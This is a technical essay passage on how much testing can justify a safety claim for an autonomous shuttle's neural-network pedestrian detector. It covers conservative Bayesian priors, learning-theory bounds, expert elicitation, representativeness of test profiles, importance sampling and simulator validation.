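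The amount of testing required depends on the prior. The uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, leads to the 29,955 failure-free demands calculated earlier. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use when they want to assume little, puts more weight near 0 and near 1. It requires only about 19,200 demands, or 54 fewer days of driving. Neither prior is neutral, because before any test the uniform prior gives the detector a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting its target, and the Jeffreys prior gives it about 64 in 10,000.

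In their study of autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues warn against choosing a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. Such a choice adds assumptions that the assessor has no evidence for. These assumptions have little effect on the conclusion when the data contain many failures, but they matter more when there are none, which is the result a safety assessor hopes for.

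### Finding the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) does not require a full prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and CBI takes the worst result over all the priors consistent with those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method for conventional software. Zhao and colleagues developed the version that fits the claim about the shuttle.

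Suppose the assessor can defend only a belief θ that the failure probability is at most ε, where ε is stricter than the target p:

$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \le \varepsilon) = \theta$$

Infinitely many priors satisfy this. Three steps lead to the one that gives the least confidence in p after n demands without a failure.

1. Cut the range of failure probabilities at ε and at p. In each of the three parts, gather the belief into a single lump. Some point in each part always leaves the final confidence unchanged, so the search needs to cover only priors with three lumps.
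2. Look at the lump between ε and p. It supports the claim, but the assessor never defended it. Moving that belief above p lowers the final confidence, so the worst prior has nothing in the middle. It has θ at or below ε, and 1 − θ above p.
3. Put each remaining lump where it does the most harm. The good lump goes exactly at ε, because the weakest of the good detectors gains least from a clean test. The bad lump goes just above p, because a detector that only narrowly breaks the limit is the hardest to catch.

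Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor's statement allows:

$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \le p \mid n \text{ demands, no failure}) \ge \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives the amount of testing:

$$n = \frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}}$$

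For the shuttle, let ε be 1 in 100,000 and θ be 0.9. Suppose that 90 of 100 detectors are exactly at ε and the other 10 are just over the limit. After 8,300 demands, about 83 of the good detectors and about 4.4 of the bad ones would still have a clean record, so good detectors would make up 95% of those with clean records.

| What the assessor starts with | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Days at 200 encounters a day |
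|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 29,955 | 150 |
| Jeffreys prior | about 19,200 | 96 |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | about 8,300 | 42 |
| CBI, θ = 0.5 | about 32,700 | 164 |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | about 57,100 | 286 |

A conservative method can therefore require less testing than the standard one, entirely because of θ. A detector just over the limit has a 44% chance of passing the six-week test, compared with 5% for the classical test, so the argument depends on the assessor's prior judgment that such detectors are unlikely. CBI requires less testing than the classical calculation when θ is above about 0.56 and more when θ is below that.

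The length of the test also depends on the gap between ε and p. If the assessor is 90% confident of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the test grows from 8,300 demands to about 14,900. If ε is 9 in 100,000, close to the limit, the test takes about 74,700 demands. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the worst prior gives no probability to values below ε.

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to RAND's problem of showing that driverless cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The 90% in their example comes from the simple, conventionally verified subsystem rather than the neural networks, so the shuttle's assessor cannot use that figure for the detector.

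### After a miss

The formula changes if the detector misses somebody during the test. A very good detector would hardly ever miss anyone, so a miss counts most heavily against the best detectors. The worst prior therefore moves the good lump from ε to the smallest failure probability the assessor allows. If that is zero, one miss eliminates all of θ, and no further testing can restore it.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also state that the failure probability has a floor. For cars they use 1 in 10¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines fail even if the software is perfect. With that floor, an assessor who has seen one death needs 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

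For the shuttle, after one miss, a floor of one in a million raises the total from 8,300 demands to about 54,100, and a floor of one in a billion raises it to about 122,600. The choice of floor can therefore more than double the total after a miss, and an assessor who has thought hard about θ may well have picked the floor in a hurry.

### Other beliefs an assessor might defend

Zhao and colleagues' safety framework for neural networks lists four forms of partial belief that an assessor can defend, alone or in combination: a confidence bound such as Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ, a limit on the average failure probability, a chance of passing a given number of tests, and some confidence that the failure probability is exactly zero. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses a confidence bound for a robot, with 90% confidence that an unsafe state leads to catastrophe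 less than 1 time in 1,000. Other extensions handle two environments at once, or several types of failure.

Confidence that a program's failure probability is zero can support lower limits than confidence that it is below some bound ε. If the assessor is 90% sure that the program has no dangerous faults, about 7,500 demands without a failure support the shuttle's limit, slightly fewer than the 8,300 needed with ε = 1 in 100,000. After about 747,000 demands without a failure, the same belief also supports a limit of one in a million, which a belief about ε = 1 in 100,000 never could. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine evidence that a program has no faults with evidence about its failure probability.

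Bishop and colleagues think experts would find such a belief easier to defend. An engineer can say that a program is simple, that parts of it have formal proofs, and that the programmers may have got it completely right. It is much harder to argue that a program is too complicated to be correct but fails less than once in ten million demands. This reasoning applies to the shuttle's stopping program but not to its detector.

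Assessors also want different conclusions. One may want confidence that the failure probability is below a limit, another the average failure probability, and a third the chance that the system will survive its next 10,000 demands. Each conclusion has its own worst-case prior, and Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong one always makes the result too optimistic. For the assessor with θ = 0.9 after 1,000 demands without a failure, the prior that is worst for confidence in the limit gives an average failure probability of 1.8 in 100,000, but the true worst case is 4.9 in 100,000.

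Until recently, researchers solved these problems one at a time, with a new proof for each combination of belief and conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved a whole family of them in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Their assessor divides the range of failure probabilities into any number of intervals and states a belief for each. The test may include failures, and the conclusion is the probability that the software will handle the next m demands correctly. They prove that the worst prior always concentrates the probability in each interval at a single point, nearly always an endpoint, and they give equations for finding these points. A computer can then solve a few equations instead of searching through all possible priors.

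They also measured how much more testing a conservative assessor needs. An assessor who fully believes the uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be free of failure. Their conservative assessor accepts only how much belief that prior places on a probability of failure per demand below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. This assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

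The starting point explains much of the tenfold gap. Both assessors begin with 99.99% of their belief on failure probabilities above 1 in 10,000. The uniform prior spreads that belief evenly up to 1, so a few thousand failure-free demands rule out nearly all of it. The worst prior concentrates it at a single failure probability, low enough that even a long test doesn't rule it out. The gap would be far smaller for an assessor with a good reason to expect a reliable system.

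If an assessor states only two intervals, one of them reaching down to zero, then after any failure the worst-case chance of future success is zero, however many demands succeeded. Salako and Muhammad accept that people will call this too conservative. They reply that the assessor has given no evidence against the worst case, and that stating a third interval removes the problem.

### Beliefs that nobody holds

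No engineer actually believes a worst prior. For the shuttle, it would mean being certain that the failure probability is either exactly 1 in 100,000 or slightly above 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues raised a version of this objection against their own method. An expert who has watched a system run perfectly for years would come to believe that its failure probability is below ε, but the method gives them no way to express that belief.

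They saw two solutions. The expert could state a second, stricter bound and their confidence in it, but people are notoriously bad at judging the far tails of a distribution. The expert could instead state some confidence that the system is perfect, but this isn't an option for a learned detector.

Salako and Muhammad answer the objection more directly, arguing that the worst prior does not represent what the assessor believes. The assessor's beliefs are the statements they were willing to defend, and the worst prior is only the most pessimistic interpretation of those statements. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) similarly describes that prior as the most conservative set of beliefs consistent with the assessor's knowledge. As the assessor becomes able to defend more statements, the result converges to that of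 ordinary Bayesian inference.

This reply is sound. The formula gives a minimum for everybody who accepts the statement about θ, whatever else they think, so a developer and a regulator with very different detailed priors can both use it. The doctoral thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* adds that a regulator can use even a hopelessly conservative result as a warning about claims that rest on looser reasoning. But if the shuttle is safer than the bus it replaces, every extra month of testing that this caution requires also leads to injuries the shuttle would have prevented.

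CBI also protects the assessor only against errors in the shape of the prior, not against a wrong θ. If the assessor claims θ = 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.5, the confidence after 8,300 clean demands should be 68% instead of 95%, and the assessor cannot detect the mistake from the clean record.

### What a small doubt does to the risk

The fault tree in the shuttle's safety case needs a single number for the detector, the chance that it misses the next person. With 95% confidence in the limit and nothing else to go on, that chance could be as high as 5%. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived the general rule for an assessor who has doubt x that the failure probability is below y:

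$$\Pr(\text{failure on the next demand}) \le (1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

With 99% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected failure probability can be as high as 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so a stricter limit hardly helps. With 99% confidence in a limit of one in a billion, the expected failure probability can still be about 1 in 100.

Engineers had been reasoning less carefully than this. The target for Sizewell B's protection software was originally 1 in 10,000, and was relaxed to 1 in 1,000 only after experts could not agree that the evidence supported the stricter figure. According to Bishop and colleagues, the argument at one stage was roughly that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. By the formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure, a level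 that few experts would claim and even fewer people would find credible.

Operating experience helps most at first, because a single success rules out a detector that always fails. If the shuttle's assessor starts with 99% confidence in the limit, one day of 200 encounters without a miss cuts the worst-case expected failure probability from about 100 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000. The probability then falls slowly towards the limit but never goes below it.

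The same arithmetic is less comforting for systems whose failures kill people. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a system with a claimed accident probability of one in a billion per demand, assuming 99% confidence in the claim and certainty that the true figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The expected risk on the next demand can then be as high as 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful safety claims turned out to be badly wrong. The shuttle can resolve such doubt in a day because a laser scanner catches the misses being counted. Here each failure counted is an accident, so an operator cannot resolve the doubt that quickly.

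In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) recommends backup claims, which are weaker limits that would hold even if the main claim failed. Safety cases often already contain the material for such claims, though it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. If the shuttle's assessor could show that the detector misses at most 1 person in 100 even if the main argument is wrong, the expected failure probability before any driving would fall from about 100 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. A short test can support a limit of 1 in 100, so a backup claim is probably the cheapest improvement the shuttle's developer could make.

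### Where θ might come from

Everything so far has taken θ as given. For a learned detector, no available source justifies a θ anywhere near 0.9 for a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, so an assessor should plan for at least the classical 30,000 demands. The candidate sources are formal robustness checks, analysis of the network's sources of error, bounds from learning theory, records of similar systems and expert judgement.

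Zhao and colleagues, in the neural network framework, begin by splitting the failure probability into three parts. Machine learning researchers call the whole quantity the generalisation error, G:

$$G(N) = \underbrace{G(N) - G_{\text{best in class}}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{best in class}} - G_{\text{best possible}}}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{best possible}}}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

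The Bayes error is the error that even the best conceivable classifier would make, because some images are ambiguous. A figure behind a wet windscreen might be a person or a coat on a stand, and two human labellers might disagree about it. The approximation error comes from the design of the network, because even the best possible setting of its weights may fall short of the best conceivable classifier. The estimation error comes from training, which may not find that best setting.

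Collecting data and defining the task affect the Bayes error, choosing the design affects the approximation error, and training affects the estimation error. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating good practice at each stage of development as an attempt to reduce the two avoidable errors, approximation and estimation, to zero, much as conventional programmers aim for fault-free programs. An assessor might then have some confidence that only the Bayes error remains.

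No number follows from this yet, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody can observe the best network of a given design or the best conceivable classifier, so the parts can't be measured separately. The paper cites work showing that training can find a global optimum, but only for the error on the training images, and a network can be perfect on those and still miss people on the street. The Bayes error alone could also exceed the target. If 1 person in 5,000 is so well hidden that no camera image would reveal them, no detector using that camera can meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

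### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory does produce numbers. The best-known bounds for neural networks are PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The developer picks a probability distribution P over the network's possible weights before looking at the data, and training leads to another distribution, Q. If a network drawn at random from Q makes no errors on n training images, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate L satisfies

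$$L \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

The KL term measures how far training moved the distribution, in units called nats. The penalty is larger for a network that had to learn a lot from its data. P is also called a prior, though it need not represent anyone's beliefs.

For many years such bounds were useless for large networks because they exceeded 100%. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a bound of about 16% for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, with a true error of about 3%. By 2021 María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a bound of about 1.5% for telling all ten digits apart, where the true error was about 1%. That bound is impressively tight, but it is still 150 times the shuttle's limit, on a much easier task. Bounds published around the same time for classifying small colour photographs of ten kinds of object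 were near 17%.

The formula shows why progress towards 1 in 10,000 will be hard. Even if training changed nothing and the KL term was zero, a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 94,000 images without an error. Each nat of KL adds 10,000 more. A KL term of 5,000, roughly what Dziugaite and Roy's network had, raises the total to about 50 million. A developer with that many labelled images could instead set aside 30,000 of them for an ordinary test.

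Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got their tight results partly by using some of the data to choose P, which makes the bound behave more like a test on the remaining data. Even a tight bound does not directly apply to θ, for two reasons. First, the theorem covers images drawn from the same source as the training set, and these may not resemble images from the shuttle's route. Second, its 95% is a classical confidence level, so the assessor needs a separate argument for treating it as a degree of belief about this detector.

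### Records of similar systems

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior for a safety claim on the record of similar systems, much as an insurer prices a new driver by looking at similar drivers. θ could be the fraction of past systems, among those that passed the same checks, that proved as good as claimed after long service, reduced a little out of prudence.

The amount of data needed is discouraging. If the assessor begins with no opinion about what fraction of such detectors reach a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, seeing eight out of eight reach it would justify a probability of 0.9 that the next one will too. But confirming at 95% confidence that one detector is that good takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss, or four years for a single shuttle. A shared repository would need eight such histories, each from a network that its developer left unchanged throughout. The assessor would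 also have to say what makes two detectors similar, given that the same code can produce a different network when trained on different streets.

A developer could also extrapolate from the trend across earlier versions of its system. Zhao and colleagues accept a forecast from a reliability growth model as a source for a prior, but not as a safety claim in itself. For self-driving cars, the plentiful data are on disengagements, when a human driver takes over. These are a poor guide to danger because drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong or miss a real problem. The forecasts would also have to be well calibrated, so that statements made with 99% confidence are true 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked calibration at that level.

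Even conventional software lacks the records needed to justify a prior. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, pointed out that nobody can judge a safety standard by counting the failures it prevents, because software of that quality is not expected to fail at all. They proposed an experiment to test whether following a standard justifies confidence that a program has no faults. Ten years later, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini were still calling for companies and regulators to study how often safety claims had been wrong, and by how much. In a 2025 talk, Strigini promised a report on airworthiness directives, the orders that aviation regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in an aircraft type already in service. The report could provide the first usable base rate for aircraft, but it would be weak evidence about neural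 networks.

### Expert judgement

Where records are missing, someone has to make a judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety systems, to do this. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation about a nuclear safety function and estimated its failure probability. They could then ask for more information, and they revised their estimates after receiving it, after seeing what the others had asked for, and after a group discussion.

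Three of the experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure probability. The rest were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than 1 demand in 100. Their average failure probability was still about 1 in 100, the edge of that range, because the small chance of a much worse system raised the average. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a discount of at least two safety integrity levels for claims that rest mainly on the quality of the development process. A two-level discount would turn a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 100.

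The experiment recorded the experts' opinions but had no measured failure probability to compare them with. Structured elicitation is meant to fill that gap. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first give a range for each of several quantities that the organisers already know. The organisers score each expert on how often the true values fall where the expert said they would, and on how narrow the ranges are. They then give experts with better scores more weight on the real question.

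For the shuttle, the test questions would have to be about the failure probabilities of other pedestrian detectors, and hardly anybody has measured those down to 1 in 100,000. Questions about easier quantities would show whether an expert is careful in general, but a person who judges error rates of 1 in 100 well may be unable to judge rates a thousand times smaller. To show with 95% confidence that they are right at least 90% of the time when they say they are "90% sure", an expert would need to give 29 correct answers in a row, each about a different detector that had been tested long enough to settle the question.

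## Whether the tests represent real use

Every formula for updating a prior assumes that the test demands come from the operational profile, meaning that each kind of encounter is as frequent in the tests as it will be in service. The shuttle can almost guarantee this by driving its normal loop and timetable with a safety driver on board, at least until the loop or the people on it change. But that takes 150 days, and a new version of the detector may need the whole test again. Developers would rather use existing images, staged scenes or simulation, each of which has its own mix of encounters.

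The mix of conditions in a test set can decide whether a detector passes. On the mix found on the shuttle's loop, the detector misses 7.7 people in 100,000, just within the limit of 10. Tested only on daylight images, it would appear to miss 1 in 100,000. On a test set split equally among daylight, dusk or rain, and people half hidden at night, it would appear to miss about 174 in 100,000, far over the limit.

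For a program with few possible inputs, engineers can record how often each one occurs. A camera almost never produces the same image twice, so engineers have to infer the profile of inputs from a sample, and every method of doing this loses some information.

### Three ways to estimate a profile

The first is to compress the images and estimate how densely they fill the compressed space. Dong and colleagues use two standard tools. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to squeeze an image into a short list of numbers z and rebuild the image from it. Kernel density estimation then places a small bump K of width h on each of the n collected points and averages the bumps:

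$$\widehat{Op}(z) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{z - z_i}{h}\right)$$

Here d is the length of the list. The compression can lose what matters most. A half-hidden person at night may be a few dark pixels, and the autoencoder can rebuild the rest of the picture well without them. The density estimate also needs far more data as d grows. Bernard Silverman calculated in 1986 that estimating the height of a bell curve at its centre to within about 30% takes 4 data points in one dimension and 842,000 in ten.

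The second way is to describe encounters by a few factors, such as weather and time of day, and count how often each combination occurs. Anybody can check the counts against weather records or pedestrian counters. However, this treats all encounters in a category as the same, and the category boundaries are partly arbitrary. Engineers also can't calculate how common a combination is by multiplying the shares of its factors, unless the factors are independent. If 20% of encounters happen in the dark and 20% in rain, multiplying gives 4% for both, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 20%.

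The third approach is to keep the data already collected and weight each category by its share in real use divided by its share in the test set. Suppose the developer has 10,000 images of each of the shuttle's three conditions. Reweighting their miss rates gives the correct 7.7 per 100,000 on average, but with a standard error of about 3.2. Most of that error comes from the easy daylight images. Daylight makes up 90% of real encounters, so one miss among those 10,000 images would add 9 per 100,000 to the estimate. Any error in the real shares also carries over to the result, and reweighting cannot correct for differences within a category, such as when all the night images come from a street with good lamps and the shuttle's loop has none.

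### Measuring how representative a set of scenarios is

Several groups have tried to express the match between tests and real use as a number, usually a distance between two distributions. Most treat their data on real driving as exact. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, treat it as a limited sample. They divide driving into 32 categories using five two-valued factors: weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. The assessor starts with a guess yₖ at the share of each category and gives that guess the weight of n₀ observations. After n real observations, of which nₖ fall in category k, the estimated share is

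$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{n_0\,y_k + n_k}{n_0 + n}$$

The total variation distance then compares these shares with the shares πₖ in the test suite:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |\pi_k - \hat\theta_k|$$

The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The assessor may not know how much weight the guess deserves, so the calculation uses a range of values for n₀ and gives a range of results.

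Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example with 1,600 artificial scenarios that deliberately overrepresent difficult conditions, for instance by giving bad weather 1.4 times its usual weight. With n₀ between 5 and 20, the distance between the suite and the estimated profile is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they conclude that the suite is highly representative. That conclusion looks circular, because the published distances grow almost exactly in proportion to n₀/(n₀ + 1,600), which is what the formula gives if the "real" observations are the suite's own counts. The suite would then differ from the estimated profile only because of the initial guess. They present the example as a simplified illustration, and they list dependence between suite and profile, which often come from the same data, as a problem for future work.

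Even a real distance D of 0.0045 would be large compared with the shuttle's target. If the detector's miss rate within each category is the same in the tests as on the road, the mismatch can change the overall failure probability by up to D times the difference between the highest and lowest category miss rates. If the detector misses everybody in one category, the change could be as large as 45 in 10,000, which is 45 times the limit. If the worst category has a miss rate of 1 in 200, the change is at most about 2.3 in 100,000, which is just within the shuttle's margin. A representativeness score therefore supports a claim about failure probability only when combined with a limit on the miss rate in the worst category. Collecting more data on the profile is a slow alternative. With 32 equally common categories, reducing the average sampling error in D to 1 in 10,000 would take about 500 million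 observations.

### What scenario-based testing leaves open

Much of the driverless-car industry tests by scenario. Testers describe a dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, vary the speeds and distances, and run the variants in simulation or on a track. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that testers using this method cannot yet determine when to stop, how much risk remains, whether the method improves safety more than ordinary driving would, or how much simulator errors affect the results.

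Testers often stop when they reach a coverage target, but coverage isn't a probability. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines it as the share of the parameter space's volume that has been verified. If the shuttle's testers cover every walking speed from 0 to 5 metres per second except those between 1 and 1.5, they have covered 90% of the range but missed the speeds at which most pedestrians walk. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) offers a stopping rule with a stated confidence. The rule assumes that a vehicle that passes one test will very probably pass similar ones, and uses this to calculate how many passes are enough. For a learned detector, that assumption is much of what the tests were supposed to establish.

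To estimate the remaining risk, Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario, which is the failure probability defined earlier with a randomly chosen driving scenario as the demand. Like the shuttle's 7.7 per 100,000, it is the sum of the failure probabilities within each scenario type, weighted by the type's share of real driving. Scenario tests can estimate the failure probability within a type if the testers also know how the variants of that type are distributed on the road, but the shares have to come from data on real use.

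Neither random testing nor dividing tests equally among scenario types is always better for improving safety. Suppose the detector has one fault that causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the testers have 5,000 tests to find it. If they draw encounters at random, they have a 61% chance of missing it. If they divide the tests equally among 50 scenario types, each type gets 100 tests. They will almost certainly find the fault if it lies within a type that makes up 0.1% of real encounters, because a tenth of that type's variants trigger it. They will miss it 95% of the time if it lies within a type that makes up 20%, because only 1 variant in 2,000 triggers it. A team could also fix many faults without making the system noticeably safer, because some faults rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each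 cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

### Importance sampling

Testers can concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate a failure probability if they correct for how often each situation really occurs. In importance sampling, they draw test cases from a distribution q of their own choosing, and weight each failure by how much more or less likely that case is in real use:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \text{ drawn from } q$$

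For the shuttle, people half hidden at night make up 1% of real encounters. Suppose the testers simulate 10,000 encounters and make half of them of this kind. Each miss in that half gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the shuttle misses 1 in 200 of these people, the testers can expect 25 misses, which add 25 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 5 per 100,000, to the estimated overall miss rate. They would need about 500,000 encounters drawn at random from the real mix to expect the same 25 misses.

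The true figure is 7.7, and the missing 2.7 comes from the other half of the simulations. Misses there are so rare that about 87% of such experiments would contain none and report roughly 5. In the rest, a single ordinary miss gets a weight of 1.98 and pushes the estimate to about 25. The estimate is right on average, but the typical experiment gives a figure that is too low, with no sign of a problem. According to *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), badly designed schemes can give significantly biased estimates. The method in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) includes the stricter condition that q must give some probability to every case that can cause an accident. Listing all those cases to check this condition would require much of the knowledge the test is meant to provide. *Importance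 Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead addresses the uncertainty by proposing confidence bounds that hold for a limited number of simulations.

Subset simulation can search for failures when nobody knows in advance where they lie. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, so that a chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes four steps of 1 in 10. At each step, the program keeps the most dangerous tenth of its simulated encounters and generates variations on them for the next step. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' views on such methods, reports that some already use subset simulation and that their main difficulty was the large number of parameters needed to describe a scenario.

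### When the simulator is wrong

Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of simulations needed to measure rare events, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator. For example, the simulator may get the frequency of an event wrong. If the testers saw 10 half-hidden people among 1,000 recorded encounters, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Their estimate of 5 per 100,000 could then be anything from about 2.4 to 9.2, however many simulations they run. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, point out that testers commonly treat the fitted traffic model as exact, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow. Their method refits the model to many resampled versions of the data and reweights the existing simulation results each time, so measuring this uncertainty needs no new simulations. It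 still assumes that real traffic follows the type of model the testers chose.

The other source is the simulated world itself. If simulated night scenes are too clean, the detector might miss 1 half-hidden person in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200. The estimate for these encounters would fall from 5 to 1 per 100,000, and extra simulations would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this false confidence. They contrast it with false alarms, which are failures that occur only in simulation. Of the 235 studies they mapped on the gap between simulation and reality, 179 tried to narrow it, but narrowing the gap does not show that what remains is acceptable. Nor is it enough for two simulators to agree, since both may differ from real driving.

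Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator directly by estimating the same failure probability from real and simulated tests. The assessor accepts the simulator if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance with a chosen confidence. Their example uses near misses, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence.

| Tests | Near misses | Estimated rate | Confidence that the gap is under 2 points |
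|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on the road | 17 | 3.4% | |
| 2,000 simulated | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 simulated | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 in an improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, and 50,000 further runs put its rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. That interval is only for the simulator, and the real rate may still differ by a couple of percentage points, a tolerance 200 times the shuttle's whole limit.

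The check is also weak when failures are rare. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 has a 95% chance of getting through 500 real encounters without a miss, and a simulator that never produces a miss would match that record perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. Failing the check is good evidence against the simulator or the real sample, but passing needs support from other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models. They have not yet worked out how to combine that evidence with the result of the check.

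### Many simulated tests and a few real ones

Instead of accepting or rejecting a simulator, an assessor can measure its error on a few real tests and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run n tests both in reality, with result Yᵢ, and in simulation, with result fᵢ. They add N tests in simulation only:

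$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the simulator's estimate, and the second corrects its average error. A refined version was tested on a robot arm that picks up objects, with each attempt scored from 0 to 1. With 60 paired tests and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone. Narrowing the interval that much with real tests would have taken over 25% more robot time. In another experiment, the real and simulated scores had almost no correlation, and the simulations did not help.

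*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the gain from a closely related method. When simulations are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what the real tests alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of real tests needed by about 80%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%.

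Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues say outright that rare extremes are not their focus. For the shuttle, the dangerous case is a person whom the detector reports in simulation and misses on the road:

$$\Pr(\text{real miss}) \le \Pr(\text{simulated miss}) + \Pr(\text{real miss, but simulated detection})$$

Simulation can easily reduce the uncertainty in the first term. If the assessor allots half the limit to the second term, showing with 95% confidence that it is within that half takes about 59,900 paired encounters without such a disagreement. The plain road test needs half as many encounters. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of real tests needed at this level only if the assessor has other grounds for believing that it reproduces the rare failures.

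Some researchers have tried to use simulators known to be inaccurate. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use a varied collection of simulators to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average. They give more weight to results they could predict well, and prove that this beats a plain average only when the reduction in variance outweighs the squared bias the weights introduce. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines simulated and real results to choose the next real test. This helps find failures, but the chosen tests are not a random sample of real use.

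### Situations nobody has seen yet

All the methods that divide real use into types share a gap, because the list of types comes from what somebody has already seen or imagined. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the size of that gap. If an observer has recorded n encounters and f₁ types have turned up exactly once, then

$$\Pr(\text{next encounter is of a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

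An encounter picked at random from the n on record has an f₁/n chance of being the only one of its type. The next encounter relates to the records much as the picked one relates to the rest, so the chance that its type is new is also about f₁/n. If the shuttle has recorded 10,000 encounters and 40 types have appeared exactly once, that chance is about 0.4%.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n to 0.62/n, where n is the number of encounters. For 10,000 encounters, that corresponds to an error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate, though the error is much smaller for most distributions.

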